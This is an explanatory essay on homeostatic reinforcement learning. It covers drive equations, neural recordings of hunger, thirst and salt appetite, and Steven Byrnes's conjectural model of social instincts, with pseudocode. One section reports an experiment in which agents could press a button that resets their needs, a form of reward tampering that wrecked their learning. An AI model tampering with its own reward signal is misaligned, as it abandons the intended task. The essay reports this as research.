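The experiment shows that concern for others doesn't appear on its own in this kind of agent, even though the partner's death ends the run for both. The drive equation has no term for the end of a run. The weight of 0.5 is a direct instruction to care about the partner, so the experiment demonstrates one way to specify concern but doesn't explain where it comes from.

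### Set points that move

*[Social] Allostasis* (Khan, 2025) gives its agents a need for company. Each agent computes how far its energy and its "socialness" are below their set points, multiplies each shortfall by a factor that grows with the food or company it can see, and acts on the larger result. The agents don't learn from reward.

Khan's main interest is allostasis, the idea that bodies keep themselves stable partly by changing their set points. When needs go unmet and resources are scarce, a signal modelled on the stress hormone cortisol rises and lowers the set point for energy. In the most elaborate agents, friendly contact also releases a signal modelled on oxytocin, which makes the agents harder to stress and less sensitive to differences in rank.

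Khan ran groups of six agents for 30,000 steps in three worlds, 24 times for each combination of world and agent type. Agents with a moving set point lived about 13% longer than agents with a fixed one, and agents with both signals lived about 29% longer. The advantage was largest when the food supply changed suddenly.

The agents with both signals also stayed closer to their set points, but this is a less convincing measure of success because an agent that lowers its set point for energy when food runs out can reduce its measured deviation without eating anything. The increase in lifespan doesn't have this problem. However, Khan did not penalize the agents for changing their set points, whereas constant adjustment seems to cause wear and tear in animals.

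Keramati and Gutkin's agent also anticipated threats, even with a fixed set point. Anticipation alone therefore doesn't show that an animal's set points move. To show that, a researcher would have to measure the level the animal defends when it has no threat to prepare for.

### When needs conflict

An agent with several needs has only one body, so it must resolve conflicts between them. Researchers compared ways of doing this long before deep learning. In a 1993 thesis, Toby Tyrrell tested several in a simulated world where an animal had to eat, drink, avoid predators and find mates. The most successful was a "free-flow hierarchy", in which every need influences the choice of movement. Schemes that choose one need and act on it alone lose the information the other needs could have provided.

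A small example with made-up scores shows the difference.

| Action | Score for hunger | Score for thirst | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the food | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Go to the water | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Go to a spot with a little of each | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The agent goes to the food if it acts only on its strongest need, and to the spot with a little of each if it adds up the scores.

Keramati and Gutkin combine the needs into one drive and one reward. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares a single learner of this kind with four separate learners, one per need. Each separate learner was rewarded only for its own need and estimated the value of every action. The agent then added the learners' estimates for each action and took the action with the highest total. Both designs received the same information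 and had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

The agent lived on a grid with a different resource near each of four locations. Each of its four needs had a set point of 5 and started at 0.5. The agent had a single life of 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its reserves ran down.

The separate learners reached their set points sooner than the single learner. They also needed almost no random exploration, while the single learner did better with a longer initial period of exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each learner's actions provide exploration for the others. When the thirst learner moves the agent to water, the hunger learner gets data from a part of the grid that its own actions would not have reached.

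Halfway through some runs, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the four variables at 20, far above its set point, so that the agent could not change it. The separate learners kept the other three in balance, but the single learner did not and showed no clear recovery.

The exponents may partly explain this second result. Dulberg and colleagues used n = 4 and m = 2, the version in which needs suppress each other. With one variable stuck 15 units from its set point, the total drive is at least 225. Correcting a deviation of 1 in another need then lowers the drive by about 0.002, compared with 1 if all the other needs were satisfied. The single learner therefore had almost no reward to learn from. With squared deviation, the stuck variable would not have affected the reward, and the single learner might have done better.

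Separate learners have problems of their own. Each one estimates the value of an action as if it would choose every later action too, which is false when four learners share a body. Adding their estimates also assumes the numbers are comparable. This was reasonable on the grid, where every need had the same scale and set point, but adding a score for energy to a score for company would require weights. A later paper from the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), connects its results to the old idea that a person consists of "multiple selves". The simulations show only that this design can be useful, which leaves open whether people are built this way.

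### A button that resets the needs

The algebra behind Keramati and Gutkin's theorem also shows that total discounted reward cannot exceed D₀, the drive at the start, because drives are never negative. An agent therefore can't increase its total reward by starving itself to enjoy a meal, as it could under Psi theory's pleasure signals if gains counted for more than losses.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether a capped reward is safe from exploitation, using agents that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents received a reward for finishing and had three needs, which were to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Their drive was the sum of the squared needs. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive started at 0.75. Some agents could also take an action that set all their needs to zero.

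Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. They learned a second task in 20 of 20 runs without the action and 0 of 20 with it.

On every layout that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and then finishing the task. A run that doesn't finish can earn at most 0.75, so giving up was not the best policy. The agents failed to learn this, and their choices stayed close to random.

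One likely reason is that frequent resets remove the guidance the needs were meant to provide. Picking up the key at the start gives a reward of 0.25. If the agent resets its needs every seven steps, as it would on average by choosing randomly among seven actions, and the needs grow slowly, picking up the key gives about 0.002. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in one comparison the agents with a reset action did worse than agents with no needs (1 success in 20 runs against 11). Penalizing the agents by 0.1 for each reset restored success at the task in every run.

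These agents failed the goal test even though the reward favoured the intended goal. Keramati and Gutkin's theorem can't rule out this kind of failure, because it applies to the best policy, which these agents never found.

### What the equation leaves open

The drive equation accepts any variable with a numerical value and a target. Metoyer's agents have a need to open doors. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) treats battery level and mission time as a navigating agent's internal state. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) applies the squared-distance formula to variables such as "stress", and its agent learns faster when stress is high.

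Yoshida and Man narrow the list by arguing that homeostatic variables should be fundamental to the agent's ability to function, so that an agent that neglects them becomes worse at looking after itself. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) similarly reserves the term "homeostatic" for variables that track an agent's "operational integrity". Battery level meets this standard, but opening doors does not. Having company would meet it only if the agent worked less well alone, which is true of many animals but not of most machines.

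The agents also have to sense their needs. Most simulations give them exact readings, while animals rely on indirect signals such as taste. Berto and colleagues describe robots that cannot read their own deficits and rely on artificial hormones instead. A delay or an error in such a signal changes what the agent finds rewarding. The drive equation can take any reading as input, so neural and hormonal evidence may be more useful for designing the sensors than for choosing the equation. Researchers have begun to use such evidence for salt appetite, for example in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*.

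The set points come from outside the model. Keramati and Gutkin treat the set points and exponents as adjusted by evolution, and suggest that the set point is the state in which members of a species are most often found. A biologist could estimate that state by measuring many healthy animals. A new kind of machine has no evolutionary history, so its designer has to choose the targets. Yoshida and Man, for example, specified that high energy should have a probability of 0.95.

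A body may not store a set point. According to "settling point" theories, weight stays steady because opposing processes balance, much as a lake's level depends on inflow and outflow. Keramati and Gutkin reply that their equation can summarise such a system just as well. This is a fair defence of the equation as a description, but an experimenter who wanted to change the animal's weight would still need to know which processes to alter.

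Social needs are the hardest to measure. Yoshida and colleagues cite recent evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus track an animal's social state and pass this information to dopamine neurons, much as they do with hunger. That supports the idea of a social set point, but a programmer still has to decide which events count as company. In Khan's simulation, touching another agent counts, whether the touch is grooming or an attack. Under the equations as written, an attack relieves the attacker's loneliness just as grooming would. The equations also make a touch of a given intensity relieve more loneliness when the agent is stressed, which is also when it may attack.

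## Hunger, thirst and salt: what neural recordings changed in the models

Anyone who uses the drive equation has to decide what the reading of each need measures. For hunger, the obvious answer was the shortage of energy. AgRP neurons become more active when a mouse goes without food, and most researchers regarded them as a gauge that follows nutrients and hormones in the blood. Written as a rule, this is

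hunger = w × (set point − stored energy)

The evidence came mainly from brain slices, stained tissue and experiments that switched the neurons on or off. In 2015, two groups recorded the neurons while mice found and ate food, and the activity did not follow the rule.

### Hunger that fades before the first bite

In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits* (2015), Chen, Lin and colleagues gave AgRP neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre in awake mice. When they put a pellet of chow in the cage of a mouse that had fasted overnight, the signal fell by 37%. On average, 96% of the fall came before the mouse took its first bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect.

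Neurons that only measured an energy deficit couldn't produce this result, because an uneaten pellet on the cage floor doesn't change the mouse's energy stores. The size of the fall in activity also depended on the type of food and on whether the mouse could reach it.

| Food | Mouse | Change in signal |
|---|---|---|
| Chow | Fasted | −37% after 5 minutes |
| Peanut butter | Fasted | −54% after 5 minutes |
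| Peanut butter in a closed container, visible | Fasted | −39% after 2 minutes |
| Peanut butter hidden under the cage, smell only | Fasted | −12% after 1 minute, gone by 8 minutes |
| Chow | Fed | No clear change |
| Peanut butter | Fed | −24% after 5 minutes |

Chen and colleagues propose that the neurons anticipate what the coming meal will do to their activity and make the change in advance. A simple version of that idea is

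hunger = w × (set point − stored energy − expected intake)

where expected intake is the chance of getting the food multiplied by the energy the mouse would take from it. Suppose w is 1, the set point is 10 and a fasted mouse has 6 units stored, so its hunger is 4. If it sees chow worth 4 units and has a 90% chance of eating it, its hunger drops to 0.4. A fed mouse wouldn't eat the chow, so its expected intake is 0 and nothing changes. It would eat peanut butter, so its signal falls below the level for a balanced mouse. A programmer therefore shouldn't stop the formula at zero, as Volkmer and Alsabah did.

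The speed at which the signal changes also matters. In one comparison, the signal fell with a time constant of 15 seconds when chow appeared and recovered with a time constant of 258 seconds when the researchers took the chow away two minutes later. In a program that copied these rates, the signal would move 98% of the way to its new value in the minute after food appeared, but only 21% of the way in the minute after food was removed.

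An optical fibre measures many cells at once, so the average could have hidden a group of neurons that responded in the opposite way. Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, used a miniature microscope to record cells individually. Activity fell in 106 of 110 AgRP neurons when hungry mice received food. A wooden block also lowered activity, but only until the mouse touched it. After training, so did a brief sound and light that signalled food, so at least part of the forecast is learned. Activity stayed low only if the mouse took in nutrients.

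This last result means the animal still needs a measure of stored energy. The recordings refuted only the idea that AgRP activity is that measure, not deficit-based models in general. In Keramati and Gutkin's agent, the drive stays the same when food comes into view, but the value function has learned that food is about to reduce it. An engineer could keep the measure of stored energy in the reward function, leave prediction to the value function, and get an agent that stops searching and starts eating at the right moment. Behaviour alone would therefore probably not have revealed the error, since both designs predict that a hungry mouse will walk up to a pellet and eat it.

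Putting the forecast inside the drive also creates a risk that the agent could starve beside food. In the example, the mouse gets 3.6 of its 4 units of relief from looking at the food, so an agent whose expected intake stayed high might sit there and never eat. Real mice seem to avoid this because the forecast expires. The effect of a smell without food disappeared within eight minutes. A programmer who included the forecast would also have to make it expire.

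Walker and colleagues found that the same neurons also respond to future fasting. This adds a term with the opposite sign to the model, because expected losses raise the signal.

### What hunger teaches

Betley and colleagues also tested what mice learn from a change in AgRP activity. When they silenced the neurons while hungry mice ate a flavoured, calorie-free gel, the mice came to prefer that flavour. When they stimulated the neurons while well-fed mice ate a flavour, the mice came to like it less. Mice also learned to avoid the side of a box where the researchers stimulated these neurons. These results fit the drive equation.

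A further experiment tested this account against the simpler idea that hunger multiplies the value of food. Mice learned to press a lever for pellets, with each pellet requiring more presses than the last. The researchers then let some of the mice eat freely and stimulated their AgRP neurons during the sessions, so that food could not switch the neurons off. If hunger multiplies the value of food, these mice should have kept pressing, because their hunger signal stayed high. If the reward is the fall in the signal, their pressing should have faded, because eating no longer lowered it. At first they pressed about as much as hungry mice. Over 15 sessions, their pressing fell nearly to the level seen without stimulation, while the hungry mice carried on as before. The stimulated mice still ate normal amounts of free food, so they had not come to dislike it.

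The result favours drive reduction but isn't decisive. Betley and colleagues could not train mice to press a lever or poke their noses into a hole to turn the neurons off, which mice should do if the activity is unpleasant and relief is rewarding. The enlarged dopamine response to food in the 2026 mouse experiments also fits multiplication better. Hunger may both make food more attractive now and help the animal learn afterwards which foods relieved it. A model with a single hunger variable can reproduce both effects, but only if the programmer uses the variable in two equations.

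### Thirst and the water still on its way

If thirst depended only on the state of the blood, an animal would drink too much, because it would keep drinking for the tens of minutes that water takes to change the blood. For example, a mouse that needed 1 ml, drank 0.2 ml a minute and absorbed nothing for 20 minutes would swallow 4 ml before its thirst began to fall. The standard homeostatic equations avoid this problem by ignoring the delay. In Yoshida and colleagues' version, whatever the agent consumes reaches its internal state at the next step.

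Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, recorded neurons in the subfornical organ, a small brain structure that monitors the blood. Going without water raised the neurons' activity. When thirsty mice got water, the activity began to fall at the first lick, held steady whenever the mouse paused, and returned to normal just as the mouse stopped drinking. Blood samples taken five minutes after water became available showed no change.

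Eating had the opposite effect. Activity rose as soon as hungry mice began to eat, before the food had made their blood more concentrated. When mice drank salty water, activity fell at first just as it did with plain water, but after about a minute the fall reversed. Together these findings suggest the rule

thirst = w × (water missing from the blood + water needed for food just eaten − water swallowed but not absorbed)

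To run it, a program has to keep an account of water in transit:

1. Add each swallow to the water in transit.
2. After about a minute, cancel the credit for a drink that is too salty to help.
3. As water reaches the blood, remove it from the account, so that it doesn't count twice.

With this rule, the mouse in the example stops after five minutes, having drunk the 1 ml it needed. Later work by Zimmerman's group supports the second step. According to Neuroscience News' *Had Enough Water?*, putting salt water into the stomach made thirsty mice drink, but not mice that already had enough water. Salt in the stomach seems to reverse the drop in thirst that drinking causes, without causing thirst itself.

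Behavioural studies had already shown that drinking isn't controlled by a simple gauge of the blood. Zimmerman and colleagues note that researchers had known for decades that animals drink roughly what they need and stop long before the water reaches their blood, and that many animals drink during meals before the food has affected their blood. A modeller could have written most of the rule from those observations. The recordings mainly showed where the brain applies the correction. The neurons that monitor the blood also receive the signals from the mouth. Researchers had expected a separate circuit elsewhere to combine the two kinds of signal.

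The recordings also showed that hunger and thirst use different evidence about the future.

| Event | Hunger neurons | Thirst neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The animal sees food or water it can't reach | Activity falls | No change |
| A learned signal predicts food or water | Activity falls | No change |
| The animal touches a wooden block or licks an empty bottle | A brief fall ends | No change |
| The animal eats or drinks | Little further change at first | Activity falls lick by lick |

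MicroPsi gives every need the same set of parameters, and a programmer who had read only the hunger studies would likely have made thirst fall at the sight of water. Probably no one could have predicted the difference between hunger and thirst from a general theory of needs.

Each lick of cold water lowered the thirst signal more than a lick of warm water. Cold, dry metal in the mouth also lowered the signal, and thirsty rodents will eagerly lick it. Cold, like the sweetness of saccharin, is a useful cue that an agent can get without meeting the need, so an AI that copies animals too faithfully could have the same flaw.

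### The lever that predicted salt

The animals in the hunger and thirst experiments had been hungry and thirsty before, so they could have learned the value of food and water. Laboratory rats, however, normally never experience a shortage of salt. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used this to test whether an animal can value something it has only ever disliked.

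The experiment used 12 rats and three metal levers. When one lever slid into the cage, a tube delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater directly into the rat's mouth. Another lever predicted sugar water, and the third predicted nothing. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and back away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day, although pressing had never produced anything. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they kept ignoring the control lever.

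Many learning algorithms store a single value for each cue and update it after every outcome:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Such methods are called model-free because the agent keeps a running score instead of a model of what will happen. If α is 0.1 and each salty squirt has a reward of −1, the lever's value after 50 pairings is about −0.99. The injection changes the rat's body but not this stored value, so the agent should back away from the lever as before. Even if salt now had a reward of +1, the agent would have to taste it seven times before the lever's value became positive, and the rats had not tasted it since the injection.

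Giving the agent its sodium level as an extra input doesn't solve the problem. A neural network could learn that the lever is good when sodium is low and bad otherwise, but only from experience of low sodium, which the agent doesn't have before the test day.

### Two ways to recompute the value

Before the lever experiment, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had proposed that the brain adjusts a stored value by a factor κ (kappa), which reflects the animal's current state. They gave two versions. Leaving out rewards further in the future, these are

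value = r × κ

value = r + log κ

where r is what the animal learned about the reward, and κ is 1 if its state has not changed since training. Multiplying can't turn repulsion into attraction. If r is −1.3, as in one of their simulations, and κ rises to 5, the product is −6.5 and the salt lever becomes more repulsive. The sum is about +0.3, so the rat approaches.

Zhang and colleagues use the multiplicative version when a cue changes between neutral and attractive, and the additive version when the cue's value changes sign. This fits the data, but the modeller has to know which case applies. The factor κ also has to be specific to salt. If it applied to every cue, the control lever would rise from 0 to 1.6 and become the more attractive of the two. So the program needs a record of which outcome each lever predicts and how good or bad that outcome was.

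Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, make that record the centre of their account. In their view, the rat learns that the lever predicts a particular taste, and works out the value of that taste from its present bodily state when it meets the lever again. As a program, this takes two lines:

predicted outcome = memory of what followed this lever

value = worth of that outcome to the body as it is now

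Keramati and Gutkin's reward for squared drive, K × (2d − K), can supply the second line, where K is now the sodium in the outcome and d is the rat's sodium deficit. If K is 2, the salt is worth −4 to a rat with no deficit and +12 to a rat with a deficit of 4. The expression expands to 2dK − K², which is a bonus that grows with the need minus a fixed penalty for too much salt. The additive version of Zhang's model therefore follows from drive reduction, so the modeller doesn't have to choose it by hand. Yoshida and colleagues similarly describe earlier models of this kind as ad hoc.

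The sign pattern also matches recordings from dopamine neurons. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt pushed the neurons' activity below baseline in balanced rats and produced peaks larger than those for sugar in sodium-depleted rats. Depletion alone did not seem to raise baseline activity. The equation likewise gives a negative reward for a balanced rat, a positive one for a depleted rat and zero when there is no salt to taste. Multiplying need by taste would give zero for the balanced rat, so these recordings are evidence for drive reduction over plain multiplication. However, the same paper suggests that salt may be the only food that changes from punishment to reward in this way.

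Other models of sodium appetite have the same basic structure. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* combines a slow signal of sodium need with a brief signal of taste, and puts the drive function inside an ordinary reinforcement learner. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* uses salt as a test case for a utility function that depends on the animal's physiology. These models explain why the taste of salt becomes rewarding, but to explain the first approach to the lever, a model must also include the animal's memory of what the lever predicts.

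It also needs an inborn rule for valuing salt, since the rats had no experience to learn it from. *Parallels and Overlap* reports that animals that have never encountered a strong salt solution prefer it as soon as they become salt-depleted. An engineer would have to write such a rule in advance for each shortage the agent might face.

Stored values probably still play a part. Once the rats had recovered their sodium balance, the salt lever lost much of its appeal but did not become as repulsive as it had been before the depletion. By then they had tasted salt while depleted and shown signs of enjoying it, which would have raised a stored value. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier experiments in which salt-deprived rats did not perform actions that had once produced salt until they had tasted it again. Dayan and Berridge conclude that brains use both stored and recomputed values. An agent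 that copied rats in this way would recompute the values of some cues and rely on stored values for many of its actions.

Observations of rats walking up to a lever overturned the stored-value model. Experiments from 1968 onwards had already found that sodium-depleted rats return to places and flavours associated with salt, and Berridge credits Frederick Toates with proposing in the 1980s that how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on the animal's current state. Robinson and Berridge also examined brain tissue, and found that the lever and the salt shortage together activated reward circuits far more than the shortage did alone. This finding helps locate the computation, but the two-line program would be the same without it.

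### The case for cell types

None of the corrected rules refers to neurons. The best argument that cells still matter is that treating "hunger" or "thirst" as a single variable hides differences that only experiments on particular cell types have revealed.

The duration of an urge is one example. AgRP neurons fall quiet when food appears, yet stimulating them makes mice eat voraciously, so how do they drive a meal? *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* offers an answer. Mice ate more if researchers had stimulated their AgRP neurons beforehand, even though the stimulation had ended when the food arrived. The same treatment of thirst neurons had no lasting effect on drinking. A program could represent this with a trace that remembers recent hunger:

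new trace = ρ × old trace + (1 − ρ) × current hunger

With ρ at 0.95 per minute, 46% of the trace remains after 15 minutes without hunger. For thirst, ρ would have to be close to 0. The equation is simple, but a modeller who had observed only ordinary meals would have had little reason to include it. A model without the trace also fails the intervention test, because it predicts that the urge to eat will end when the stimulation ends.

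Hunger and thirst may also drive learning in different ways. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* attributes drinking to relief from an unpleasant signal, while the work on lasting hunger attributes eating to a positive one. Betley and colleagues found that mice avoid stimulation of either the hunger or the thirst neurons, so the disagreement about hunger isn't settled. If hunger and thirst do drive learning differently, an agent with one reward equation for all its needs would be a poor model of a mouse.

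Thirst has several parts. *Distinct CCK-positive SFO neurons are involved in persistent or transient suppression* (Matsuda, Hiyama and colleagues, 2020) reports that one group of neurons in the subfornical organ suppresses drinking for a long time and another suppresses it briefly. *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) explains that eating and drinking also use two different circuits to adjust vasopressin, the hormone that makes the kidneys save water. In the thirst rule above, food and water are just terms with opposite signs in one sum. Disabling one of the circuits would presumably remove one term and leave the other, and a modeller could predict that only by knowing that the terms are physically separate.

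Brain scans of people and animals had not detected rapid changes in the subfornical organ during drinking, which encouraged the view that its neurons only monitor the blood. Scans can't distinguish the neurons there that promote thirst from the neighboring ones that suppress it. Researchers had to record one cell type at a time to discover that the model was wrong, although they could state the correction in a single line.

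An engineer may only need to read the results and add the missing variables, though nobody knows how many are still missing. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* reports, for example, that the likely AgRP neurons of mice with unlimited food fired faster in the afternoon than in the morning, although mice eat very little during those hours. None of the hunger rules above explains why the extra activity didn't make them eat. A programmer could add a threshold that changes with the time of day, but someone would first have to find out what sets that threshold.

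## Human social instincts as a reward function: Steven Byrnes's programme

The rules for hunger, thirst and salt all start from something the body can detect without learning, such as the taste of sodium or the concentration of the blood. But people also get upset when a friend loses a job, which no inborn sensor can detect, because people have to learn what jobs are and who their friends are.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now does AI safety research at the Astera Institute, has worked on this puzzle since 2019. In *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he describes the brain as running a reinforcement learning algorithm whose reward function has dozens of inborn terms, such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good". An engineer can read the reward function of a chess program without understanding the network it has trained. Byrnes wants a similarly readable account of people's inborn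 motives, especially the social ones. He thinks someone may build an AI that learns as the brain does, and that its designers will need to know how to make it care about people.

### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that "learn from scratch" and parts that don't. A part learns from scratch if its outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through experience. A neural network that starts with random weights learns from scratch, even though an engineer chose its architecture and learning rule.

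*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which Byrnes revised in 2026, puts more than 90% of the human brain in the Learning Subsystem, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes compares its contents to "business logic", the programmers' term for code that implements specific rules, such as which forms a company must attach to its tax return. One inborn rule might raise goosebumps when the body is cold. Another might respond to undernourishment by producing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, reducing fertility and dulling pain.

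The Steering Subsystem also trains the Learning Subsystem through reward. The cortex may run similar learning algorithms in squirrels and people, but squirrels are rewarded for burying nuts and people for winning respect. Similarly, one learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on which game it is rewarded for winning.

Each subsystem needs its own senses. Mice run away when a dark shape expands overhead, because it may be a bird of prey. The genome can't attach this reaction to particular neurons in the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns and the neurons that will represent birds aren't fixed in advance. The mouse instead has an inborn detector in its brainstem. Its cortex learns to recognise things for which no inborn detector could have evolved, such as one particular tree.

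### What an engineer could leave out

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), Byrnes argued that a brain can do something simple in a hopelessly complicated way. One of his examples is a cluster of about thirty neurons that produces rhythmic movements in the stomachs of crustaceans. An engineer can produce a rhythm with a line of code, but researchers still can't fully explain how the cluster works, despite mapping its connections and studying it for decades.

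Byrnes generalises from this that anything useful a circuit does for an animal must exploit some regularity in the animal's world, so he expects people to be able to understand and program that function. The wiring may still have side effects and odd tricks that nobody ever works out. He even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the nervous system of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons, because "human intelligence" refers to a known set of abilities, while any detail of the worm's nervous system might be an accident or an adaptation to a rare emergency.

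Byrnes is much more confident in this argument for the cortex than for the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution would have kept an inborn reaction that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in 499, but there might be no simple account of what that reaction computes.

Byrnes thinks a capable brain-like AI would need only a few inborn drives, perhaps curiosity and a tendency to attend to human speech, and that engineers could write these fairly easily. He doesn't think it would need sympathy or guilt. He points to people, often called high-functioning sociopaths, who can plan, learn science and run their own lives while apparently lacking some of the usual social instincts. Engineers could therefore build the AI without knowing how sympathy works, and Byrnes warns that the circuitry behind altruism might be "a frightfully complicated mess". His claim that brain-like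 AI requires little neuroscience is about intelligence, and he is least sure that it holds for the social instincts, which he most wants to copy.

### The grounding problem

Byrnes holds that everything a person knows consists of links between unlabelled patterns of activity, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Suppose one pattern represents the thought "my friend is suffering". The Steering Subsystem ought to respond with distress, but it can't distinguish this pattern from the one for "my soup is cold". Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. Volkmer and Alsabah's agents did not face it, because a programmer had labelled every agent and action for them.

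*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, last revised in 2025, argues that the genome can't wire the neurons that represent a friend to a distress circuit, because which neurons those are depends on what the person has learned. It also argues that saying the brain learns the connection isn't enough, because a learning algorithm needs feedback on whether it is right.

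Goslings face a simpler version of the problem. They follow whatever large object they see during a critical period 13 to 16 hours after hatching, which is usually their mother but can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests the following mechanism:

1. A crude inborn detector in the brainstem responds to anything roughly mother-like.
2. During the critical period, this detector trains a learned recogniser, which picks up the detailed appearance of the object.
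3. After the critical period, training stops for good.
4. The recogniser's output runs along a fixed, inborn path to the Steering Subsystem, which rewards the gosling for staying close.

The genome needs to specify only a rough detector, a learner and a rule for when to learn, not what the mother looks like. Byrnes offers this as practice with the method and has not checked it against research on geese. His account of sympathy uses the same parts, but they have to detect a feeling in somebody else's mind.

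### From a face to a feeling

Byrnes sets out that account mainly in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he first posted in 2024 and has since revised several times. A 26-page preprint version followed in May 2026.

Byrnes's account starts with inborn detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices, touch and smell. He is confident that they exist because nearly all animals have inborn ways of behaving towards their own species. He proposes that in people these detectors trigger a "social attention reflex", which lasts a fraction of a second.

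The next part is the short-term predictor, a small learning circuit that tries to anticipate one reaction of the Steering Subsystem. In its simplest form, it adds up its inputs x, each multiplied by a weight w, and adjusts the weights after seeing what happened:

new w = old w + learning rate × (actual reaction − predicted reaction) × x

If the inputs are concepts in the cortex and the reaction is sudden alarm at seeing a spider, the predictor learns to respond to the word "spider" and to the thought of one behind the sofa. Its output can then trigger the alarm without the sight of a spider. The social attention reflex also has a predictor, so thinking about an absent friend can trigger that reflex.

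A reader objected that this theory implies a person who sees a spider land on an exercise bike should become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes partly accepts this, and thinks the person learns a faint fear of that bike, the basement it is in and the lighting there. But he thinks the fear is usually too weak to notice and fades after a few uneventful encounters with other bikes.

To read feelings, the brain needs a predictor that Byrnes calls an "interoceptive concept finder" (interoception is the sense of the body's own state). This predictor receives only the cortex's learned concepts of feelings. When a person is pleased and attending to the feeling, it learns which of those concepts goes with the Steering Subsystem's pleasure signal. Byrnes compares the predictor to a linear probe, a simple program that AI researchers train to find out what a neural network represents.

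The cortex also learns that pleasure goes with smiling. When the person sees Zoe smile, the social attention reflex briefly cuts the feeling concepts off from the person's own body, so other thoughts determine which of those concepts become active. Since the person is looking at Zoe, her smile activates the concept of pleasure. The predictor responds as it would to the person's own pleasure, but because the reflex is active, the Steering Subsystem treats the response as information about Zoe.

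This differs from a prediction of how Zoe will make the person feel. An earlier version of the theory illustrates the difference with an example in which Zoe is a tyrannical boss. The Steering Subsystem needs two predictors. One uses sights and sounds and learns that talking to Zoe is stressful, while the other uses concepts of feelings and responds when Zoe herself seems stressed.

The predictor must also stop learning while it is responding to someone else's feelings. To see why, suppose, with made-up numbers, that a pain predictor has one input for the concept of pain, with a weight of 1, and one for "this is someone else", with a weight of 0. Seeing a friend in pain activates the first input at 0.4 and the second at 1, so the predictor's output is 0.4. The observer's own body is fine, so the actual reaction is 0 and the output counts as an error. With a learning rate of 0.5, the output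 drops to 0.17 the next time and 0.07 the time after that, as the predictor learns not to respond to other people's pain. Byrnes avoids this by setting the learning rate to zero unless the observer is attending to their own body.

### Sympathy reward as a program

The Steering Subsystem can turn a signal for how another person seems to feel into reward. Byrnes proposes that two more variables determine the result. One runs from enemy to friend and sets the sign, so a friend's pleasure is rewarding and an enemy's is unpleasant. The other is arousal, the momentary jump in alertness on recognising someone, which indicates how much is at stake. A person may feel equally warm towards a neighbour and a boss but react more strongly to the boss's mood.

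The pseudocode below combines the pieces. "C" marks a line that is conjecture. "C+" marks a conjecture for which Byrnes gives no formula or number, so the code uses a made-up one.

```
def social_reward(senses, cortex, body):

    # 1. Is the agent perceiving a person, or thinking of one?
    seen     = inborn_person_detector(senses)    # face, voice, touch or smell
    imagined = person_predictor(cortex) > 0.5    # C+ learned
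    reflex   = seen or imagined                  # C  social attention reflex

    # 2. If not, learn to recognise the agent's own pleasure.
    if not reflex:                               # C
        if attending_to(body):                   # C  otherwise, no learning
            guess = pleasure_finder(cortex)      # C
            error = body.pleasure - guess        # C
            pleasure_finder.learn(error)         # C
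        return 0                                 # C

    # 3. If so, use the same predictor to read the other person.
    disconnect(cortex.feelings, body)            # C  for a fraction of a second
    theirs = pleasure_finder(cortex)             # C  below 0 means displeasure

    # 4. Turn the reading into reward.
    friend = friend_or_enemy(cortex)             # C+ from -1 to 1
    stakes = body.arousal                        # C  from 0 to 1
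    return friend * stakes * theirs              # C+ sympathy if friend > 0
```

Only the function's opening line and the inborn detector involve no conjecture. Byrnes is more confident about the earlier steps than the later ones. He regards the detectors and predictors as solid, feels "pretty good" about attention switching, and calls the social circuits speculative and oversimplified at best.

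Some made-up numbers show how the last line works.

| Situation | Friend or enemy | Stakes | Seems to feel | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour is in pain | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.24 |
| A boss is in pain | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.48 |
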